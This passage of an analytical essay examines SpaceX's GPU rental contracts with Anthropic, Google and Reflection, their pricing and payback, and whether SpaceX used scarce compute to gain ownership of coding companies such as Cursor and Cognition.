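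These exits make the headline totals misleading. Over their full terms, the first three contracts would bring in about $81 billion. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors (2026) calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Anthropic and Google had firmly committed to at most $9 billion of their roughly $75 billion. This is a little low because it assumes that Anthropic could give notice from the first day, but according to the prospectus it must wait three months. With that correction, each of the three customers is bound for about six months, which at full rates comes to $7.5 billion for Anthropic, $5.5 billion for Google and $0.9 billion for Reflection, or $13.9 billion in all. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales, so SpaceX apparently counts only the months that customers cannot cancel.

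It isn't clear which side wanted the short commitment. Musk wrote on 28 May that it "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very tight. He had a reason to say this two weeks before the listing, since investors might otherwise have concluded that Anthropic was unwilling to commit. But his account fits the prospectus, in which SpaceX stressed that it could take the capacity back for its own projects.

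The disclosed terms of these three contracts give SpaceX no shares in its customers, no option to buy them and no use of their data. Anthropic explicitly keeps the rights to its content, models and related data. SpaceX's agreement with Cursor, signed weeks earlier, included an option to buy the company and was expected to give SpaceX access to developers' data.

Some of the companies own stakes in others. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, long before it rented data-centre capacity from the company. Constantin notes that Nvidia put about $800 million into Reflection in 2025, and Reflection now pays SpaceX to use Nvidia's chips. Reflection's contract is therefore weaker evidence of independent demand than the other two, though it is also by far the smallest.

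SpaceX has not named the customers behind the two later deals. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, announced the second at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). Johnsen put the total at $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), a Russian trade report. Anthropic, Google, Reflection and the September customer account for all of it, so the total seems to leave out the six-month deal from July. The two unnamed deals have almost the same monthly fee, and the September one may partly extend or replace the July one.

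### What a GPU costs

Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out at about $8,360 per GPU, or roughly $11.50 an hour in an average month of 730 hours. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs is about $3,850 per GPU, or $5.30 an hour.

Both prices include supporting equipment. Anthropic's contract covers conventional processors, storage and fast networking as well as GPUs. Customers pay for every hour, whether or not they use the machines. If Google kept its GPUs busy 70 per cent of the time, each hour of GPU use would cost about $16.40. Advertised cloud prices are a poor comparison for these contracts because they usually apply to one named chip and often to much shorter rentals.

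Google is paying more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic. Market prices are very unlikely to have doubled in the month between the two contracts, so differences in hardware probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic's GPUs are spread across both sites, including the older Colossus, while Google may be getting mainly newer chips. A stronger market could also explain part of the gap, as Johnsen told investors that the economics had improved with each agreement.

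The rental fees are more usefully compared with the cost of building the capacity. Johnsen said that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX spent about $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter, while its capacity rose by 0.4 gigawatts. capefearadvisors estimates that Google's GPUs need about a fifth of a gigawatt, which would cost $7.9 billion at that price per gigawatt. Google's fee of $11 billion a year would cover that in just under nine months. If Anthropic's GPUs each used as much power as Google's, they would cost about $23 billion, which Anthropic's fees would take a year and a half to cover.

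This calculation is crude. It leaves out electricity and staff costs, which would lengthen the payback period, and it probably includes some spending on capacity that arrived after the quarter. Excluding that spending would shorten the period. But the calculation makes Johnsen's claim believable at Google's price, though not at Anthropic's.

PitchBook's estimate that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month is not believable. It is based on a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion for a gigawatt. SpaceX's AI segment spent about $20 billion on capital investment in the fifteen months to March and had about a gigawatt by then, so PitchBook's figure must leave out the chips.

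### The third quarter

Rent increased SpaceX's revenue within months. The AI segment, which SpaceX has renamed Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second. Analysts had expected $6.47 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The segment brought in more than the division that includes Starlink, which made $5.25 billion in revenue.

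The AI business also made an operating profit of $431 million, after losing $1.3 billion in the second quarter and, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, $2.5 billion in the first. The profit is consistent with SpaceX's total operating income of $2.79 billion, of which the Starlink division earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets together, so the rocket business roughly broke even.

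At full contract rates, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in rent over the three months and Reflection $450 million, a total of $4.2 billion, or 56 per cent of the AI segment's revenue. This is an estimate from the contracts, because SpaceX's published breakdown does not separate rent from other sales. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), SpaceX reported $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", a category that must also include revenue from Cursor and Grok.

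The estimate leaves $2.8 billion of that category unexplained. SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the quarter, which at a run-rate of $4 billion would have added about half a billion. Grok and X's subscriptions would have to account for the other $2.3 billion, which is hard to believe. In the second quarter, everything in the segment except rent, including advertising, came to less than $1 billion. If that part of the business had not grown, rent in the third quarter would have been about $6 billion. SpaceX says that Grok did grow, so rent was probably between $4.2 billion and $6 billion. Google may have paid part of the rent above the estimate, because SpaceX was bringing Google's capacity online through September at a reduced fee.

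In the previous quarter, the new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue, or about 63 per cent, and accounted for nearly all of its growth since the first quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) overstated their share by attributing the division's revenue almost entirely to renting out GPUs.

The AI segment's capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Most of that spending has yet to reduce the segment's operating profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years. Over the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI infrastructure and other AI equipment, while the segment's revenue was about $11 billion.

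### How scarce was compute?

The tenants themselves are the best evidence of a shortage. Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet it agreed to pay a competitor $11 billion a year. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the deal would help the company meet demand. Anthropic was willing to depend on a rival even more, renting about three times as many GPUs as Google. Two further deals at more than $1 billion a month suggest SpaceX had little trouble finding customers for whatever it built next.

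But in the spring SpaceX itself had hundreds of thousands of GPUs to spare. Developers were abandoning its model, so compute was much less scarce for SpaceX than for companies whose models were in heavy demand. The rentals made sense for both sides because an hour on a GPU was worth more to Anthropic, which could sell the output, than to SpaceX.

The shortage may end before the contracts do. Musk told investors in August that he expected it to continue, but that SpaceX's own capacity might be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, up from just over 2 a year earlier. Other companies are building too. The research firm Gartner estimates, according to EconoTimes, that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion by 2030, against at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue. The telecoms analyst Craig Moffett argues that businesses outside the technology industry will eventually have to pay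 for the boom. If prices fall, SpaceX's tenants can leave or renegotiate within months, but SpaceX will still own the chips.

### What SpaceX gives up by lending to a coding company

If a GPU would otherwise stand idle, lending it costs SpaceX almost nothing beyond electricity and wear. That may have been roughly the case in April, when SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor and had not yet signed any of these contracts. Once other companies were willing to rent the same machines, lending them meant giving up the full rent.

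Renting out the 50,000 GPUs for Cursor would earn SpaceX $2.3 billion a year at Anthropic's rate, or about $5 billion at Google's. SpaceX still forgoes that income now that it owns Cursor.

SpaceX would give up nothing by renting GPUs to an independent company such as Cognition at the market price, but that price is very high for a company of Cognition's size. Twenty thousand GPUs would cost about $920 million a year at Anthropic's rate and $2 billion at Google's, both more than Cognition's run-rate revenue of about $800 million in August. Google is also much more likely than a start-up to be able to keep paying.

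SpaceX could offer a discount, but charging half of Google's rate for those 20,000 GPUs would cost it $1 billion a year in lost rent. It would presumably want something of similar value in return, such as shares, usage data or a commitment to use Grok. At the $40 billion valuation Cognition was discussing with investors in August, $1 billion would have bought 2.5 per cent of the company.

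## Did SpaceX turn compute into ownership? The argument tested

Cognition could in principle have paid for SpaceX's processors with shares, though neither company has announced such a contract. In August 2026 the news site RuntimeWire and other commentators saw a single strategy behind the Cursor purchase and the reported interest in Cognition. On their reading, SpaceX uses scarce compute to get hold of coding products, and through them developers and training data. Asplund had explained the Cursor deal in much the same way in June. The argument has five premises:

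1. Coding companies lack compute, and SpaceX has plenty of it.
2. SpaceX trades that compute for ownership and not only for cash.
3. Owning a coding product brings developers to Grok.
4. Usage data from the product improves SpaceX's models.
5. The approach to Cognition repeated what SpaceX had done with Cursor.

RuntimeWire cautioned that nobody had reported that SpaceX had rights to Cognition's data or an option to buy the company, as it had with Cursor. The argument's premises are also fairly independent. For instance, SpaceX could have won Cursor because of its compute and still learn little from Cursor's data.

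### Do coding companies lack compute?

Cursor needed compute when it signed the April agreements. It wanted a model of its own, and it was losing money serving customers. Amplifying, which publishes profiles of AI companies, reports that Cursor says it did over 85 per cent of the work on Composer 2.5, the model it released in May. The rest comes from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. If the 85 per cent refers to training compute, Cursor used more than five times as much on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used on its model. Doing that again with a larger model would take a lot of GPUs.

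But coding companies arguably lack money rather than processors, which anyone with a few billion dollars can rent. Cognition released SWE-1.7 without any announced help from SpaceX, and it has raised more than $6 billion this year. A coding company also doesn't have to train a leading model. It can adapt an open one and sell access to Claude and GPT for the hardest work.

In a shortage, though, a supplier will prefer a tenant like Google to a start-up that might run out of cash. A start-up that can pay in shares or engineering work may get capacity it could not rent. This describes Cursor in April 2026 quite well, but Cognition much less so, because investors kept offering Cognition as much money as it wanted.

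### Ownership or rent

Of SpaceX's known compute contracts, only the one with Cursor included an option to buy the company. The others are ordinary rentals, as far as their disclosed terms show. SpaceX signed the Cursor agreement in April, before any of the rentals, when it had spare processors.

Even for Cursor, the compute was worth little next to the $60 billion price, which SpaceX paid in shares. If SpaceX lent Cursor 50,000 GPUs for the four months between the April announcement and the August closing, the rent at Anthropic's rate would have been about $770 million, or 1.3 per cent of the price. At Google's rate it would have been $1.7 billion, still less than 3 per cent.

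The compute may have been worth more to SpaceX than its rental value. On the day the deal closed, Cursor described the purchase as the end of a process that began with the April partnership to speed up its model training. Without that partnership, Cursor would probably have closed its $2 billion funding round, and SpaceX would have had to bid later for a richer company with other potential buyers. The idle processors may therefore have helped SpaceX secure an exclusive option on Cursor, whose revenue then doubled within months.

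But SpaceX also offered about 20 per cent more than the $50 billion valuation that investors had reportedly accepted, and up to $10 billion if the purchase fell through. Cursor's owners might well have agreed to those terms without any compute. I think compute helped SpaceX get the option, which its highly valued shares then let it use.

### How other suppliers took stakes in AI companies

Trading compute for part of an AI company was common before SpaceX tried it. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, they received shares or rights to a share of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted. The AI companies committed to spending much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

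An example with invented figures shows why a cloud company likes this arrangement. It invests $1 billion in a start-up, which agrees to spend $800 million of it on the investor's cloud. If the service costs $400 million to provide, the investor has spent a net $600 million on shares with a nominal price of $1 billion. That $400 million discount is real only if the machines would otherwise have been idle. If another customer would have paid $800 million for the same capacity, the investor has given up that income, and the shares have cost it the full $1 billion. This is a good reason for SpaceX to have wanted shares in April but rental income by June.

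The commission's staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for AI companies to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The concern about information also applies to SpaceX, which told investors in the spring that it expected access to Cursor's developer data.

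The practice has continued on a larger scale. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon already had a stake in Anthropic, so it now backs two direct competitors and sells computing to both.

SpaceX, by contrast, bought all of Cursor. Ownership gives SpaceX control over the product, but OpenAI said in August that its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Buying a 20 per cent stake might not have triggered that right. A minority stake can also be very profitable. Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and its holding of roughly 27 per cent was worth about $135 billion in October 2025.

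### Has Cursor brought developers to Grok?

SpaceX at first left Cursor's product and brand alone. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor kept its name and announced no change of leadership. Cursor had even bought another company, Firetiger, the day before the deal closed. On 30 November, Cursor became Grok Build, a name SpaceX already used for a coding agent that runs in the terminal, where programmers type commands.

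The renamed product still offers other companies' models. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and now a senior vice president at SpaceX's AI business, promised to continue to "double down" on that choice, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). SpaceX is also trying to attract users of competing products. *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the terminal version can import a developer's Claude Code settings and continue sessions that began in Claude Code or Codex.

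Cursor nearly lost OpenAI's models. OpenAI had set a cutoff date of 12 November and refused to supply new models in the meantime, including Astra, which it was preparing to release. It reportedly extended the deadline before Constantin reported the new agreement in December. The effect on most users was probably small. Truell said OpenAI's models made up only about 5 per cent of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts.

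Claude matters far more to Cursor, and Anthropic did not withdraw it. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, called Cursor a trusted partner and said Anthropic was adding capacity for Claude there, according to Beam AI, which sells AI agents. Anthropic had treated Windsurf differently when OpenAI was trying to buy it. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) suggests that SpaceX's compute may explain the difference. The State of AI, a website about the industry, says more bluntly that by cutting off Cursor, Anthropic would be enforcing its terms against the company that rents it compute.

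If that is right, compute also gave SpaceX a competitor's continued cooperation, which RuntimeWire's reading leaves out. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, its largest tenant, which can leave at short notice. Anthropic had a simpler motive as well, which was to keep a big customer. Cursor reportedly once brought in 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Amplifying, though that share must have fallen a great deal since.

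There is little evidence on how many developers choose Grok. IDC wrote in September that Grok 4.6 had gained "meaningful adoption" in Cursor, but gave no number. Vantage's *Model index*, which tracks what companies spend on AI models, put "Cursor Grok 4.5" at 3.0 per cent of spending in the first part of August. It had risen five places in a month to sixth. Claude models accounted for more than 85 per cent. Vantage's customers are not a representative sample of Cursor's users, and the figures are too early to show much about Grok 4.6.

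Spending also understates the use of a cheap model. tbreak, a technology news site, lists Grok 4.6 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $2.60 with Grok 4.6 and $8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Grok 4.5 also cost about a third as much as the alternatives, its 3 per cent of spending would have paid for 8 or 9 per cent of the work.

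Owning Cursor lets SpaceX promote Grok inside it. Subscribers got twice the usual allowance of Grok 4.6 in its first week, so some of the early adoption may reflect the offer more than the model. Pushing much harder would be risky, because many developers chose Cursor for the freedom to use whichever model they liked. But SpaceX doesn't need to win most of them. Developers had largely stopped using Grok by April, so handling even a tenth of Cursor's work would be a large improvement.

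There is little sign that customers left in the first weeks. Ehsan reports that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the closing and 30 September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, compared with the roughly $4 billion that Asplund estimated in June. On these figures, Cursor was still growing, but much more slowly than in the spring, when its run-rate doubled. The new owner and competition from Codex are possible reasons. SpaceX has not yet reported results for the period after OpenAI's original cutoff date, and the new name is only days old.

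Cursor's staff have strong financial reasons to stay. SpaceX's accounts list a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future service. Cursor had about 700 employees in June, by Amplifying's count, so the awards average about $33 million per employee, though the founders presumably get far more. There is no public count of departures since August.

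### What Cursor's data added to Grok

SpaceX and Cursor have released three Grok models together: Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 later in the year. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers described Grok 4.5 as a model for coding, agentic tasks and office work, and considered SpaceX late to that market.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says the model equals GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The individual results that tbreak gives are more mixed:

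| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 (%) | Competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9 | 70.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 61.3 | 63.6 (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5 | 56.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| DeepSWE | 65.9 | 73 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench | 26 | 34.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Grok 4.6 was clearly a serious coding model in August, at a low price, but 中财网 overstated its results by writing that it led on coding benchmarks. Grok nearly matched Anthropic's model on CursorBench, but Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' sessions and helped to train Grok, so the benchmark may favor Grok. Grok did worst on two tests with no such connection to Cursor. This is only weak evidence that CursorBench favors it, because the table compares Grok with different competitors on different tests.

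None of these scores shows what Cursor's data contributed. Cursor says Grok 4.7 uses a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and was trained for longer with reinforcement learning, on harder tasks. Either change could have improved the model without any customer data. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because Grok 4.7 scored 48.6 per cent on CursorBench 4.1, while Grok 4.6's score comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.

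To measure the effect of the data, SpaceX would have to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with Cursor's records and once without. It has published no such test. The closest evidence is Cursor's experiment with live training on Composer 1.5, which brought only modest gains. The records can also supply realistic tasks for simulated training, and it seems plausible to me that these would help with the long, difficult jobs Grok 4.7 emphasizes. But Cursor's engineers could have designed many of those tasks from their own experience.

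Privacy settings limit what SpaceX can use, and so does Claude's popularity. Reinforcement learning relies on reactions to the model being trained, so a developer's response to Claude's edit is of little use for updating Grok with it. SpaceX could instead train Grok to imitate Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, but AI companies' terms generally forbid customers from building competing models this way. OpenAI had this worry about Cursor, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. IDC says the violation was training Grok on OpenAI's outputs, and notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

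So SpaceX gets its most useful data mostly when developers choose Grok or Composer. If only a tenth of them do, the loop can use at most a tenth of Cursor's traffic, and privacy settings reduce that further. Cursor is large enough that this could still be millions of sessions.

The dates are another difficulty for the argument. SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before the purchase closed, so the April compute agreement was enough for them to train models together without SpaceX owning Cursor. Ownership does make the cooperation permanent and keep competitors from making Cursor a better offer, which may be worth a lot.

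### Was Cognition a second case?

SpaceX's alleged approach to Cognition would support the argument only if it happened, and both chief executives deny that it did. Even in the account from Bloomberg's sources, the approach was separate from the talks about compute, whereas Cursor took the compute and granted the option together. RuntimeWire's caveat matters because a company that only rents processors from SpaceX would be in Anthropic's position, not Cursor's.

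The Next Web argued that renting computing power to Cognition would still give SpaceX leverage, because Cognition would come to depend on the infrastructure of the company that had tried to buy it. The risk would depend on the contract. If SpaceX could take its GPUs back on 90 days' notice, as it can with Anthropic, it could disrupt a long training run or demand a higher price. But Cognition could move to another supplier of Nvidia processors in that time, and it has the money to cover the cost. SpaceX would have had more leverage over a company that was short of cash and had built its software around a single supplier.

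Cognition would also have brought SpaceX fewer developers and less data than Cursor did, so if SpaceX did approach Cognition, it probably did so for another reason.

### Other reasons to buy a coding company

A wish to remove a competitor would explain very little about SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, since SpaceX sold hardly any coding software at the time. It would explain the attempt to buy Cognition slightly better, because Devin and Windsurf compete with Cursor. But Cursor would still have had to compete with Claude Code and Codex, which are both much larger than Cognition, so SpaceX could not have raised Cursor's prices just because Cognition was no longer independent.

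The wish to impress shareholders is harder to dismiss as a motive. SpaceX announced the Cursor option less than two months before its listing, and 中财网 notes that it promoted its AI strategy heavily to investors. A well-known product with fast-growing sales made that strategy more convincing than Grok could alone. But Cursor still contributes only a small share of the AI segment's revenue, with $608 million, or about 8 per cent, of the $7.6 billion third-quarter total that Gerut reported in October. If the aim was to lift the shares, it has not worked so far. They closed at $137.92 on the day of the renaming, 2 per cent above the listing price.

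Hiring is a better explanation, at least for Cursor. Two of its senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had already moved to xAI in March, according to Vucense, a technology site. This shows that Musk wanted Cursor's people and could hire some of them without buying the company. Buying it brought in the whole team, and the $23.4 billion in share awards suggests how badly SpaceX wanted that team to stay. The awards are about thirty times the rental value of 50,000 GPUs over those four months. Musk also told Cursor's staff in August that his AI company had fallen behind, which fits this explanation.

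SpaceX's most convincing motive for wanting Cognition is the company's business customers, which fits Bloomberg's account of SpaceX's interest in Cognition's commercial progress. Cognition worked more closely with some large companies than Cursor did. SpaceX would have had good reason to want those relationships even if it had no spare compute.
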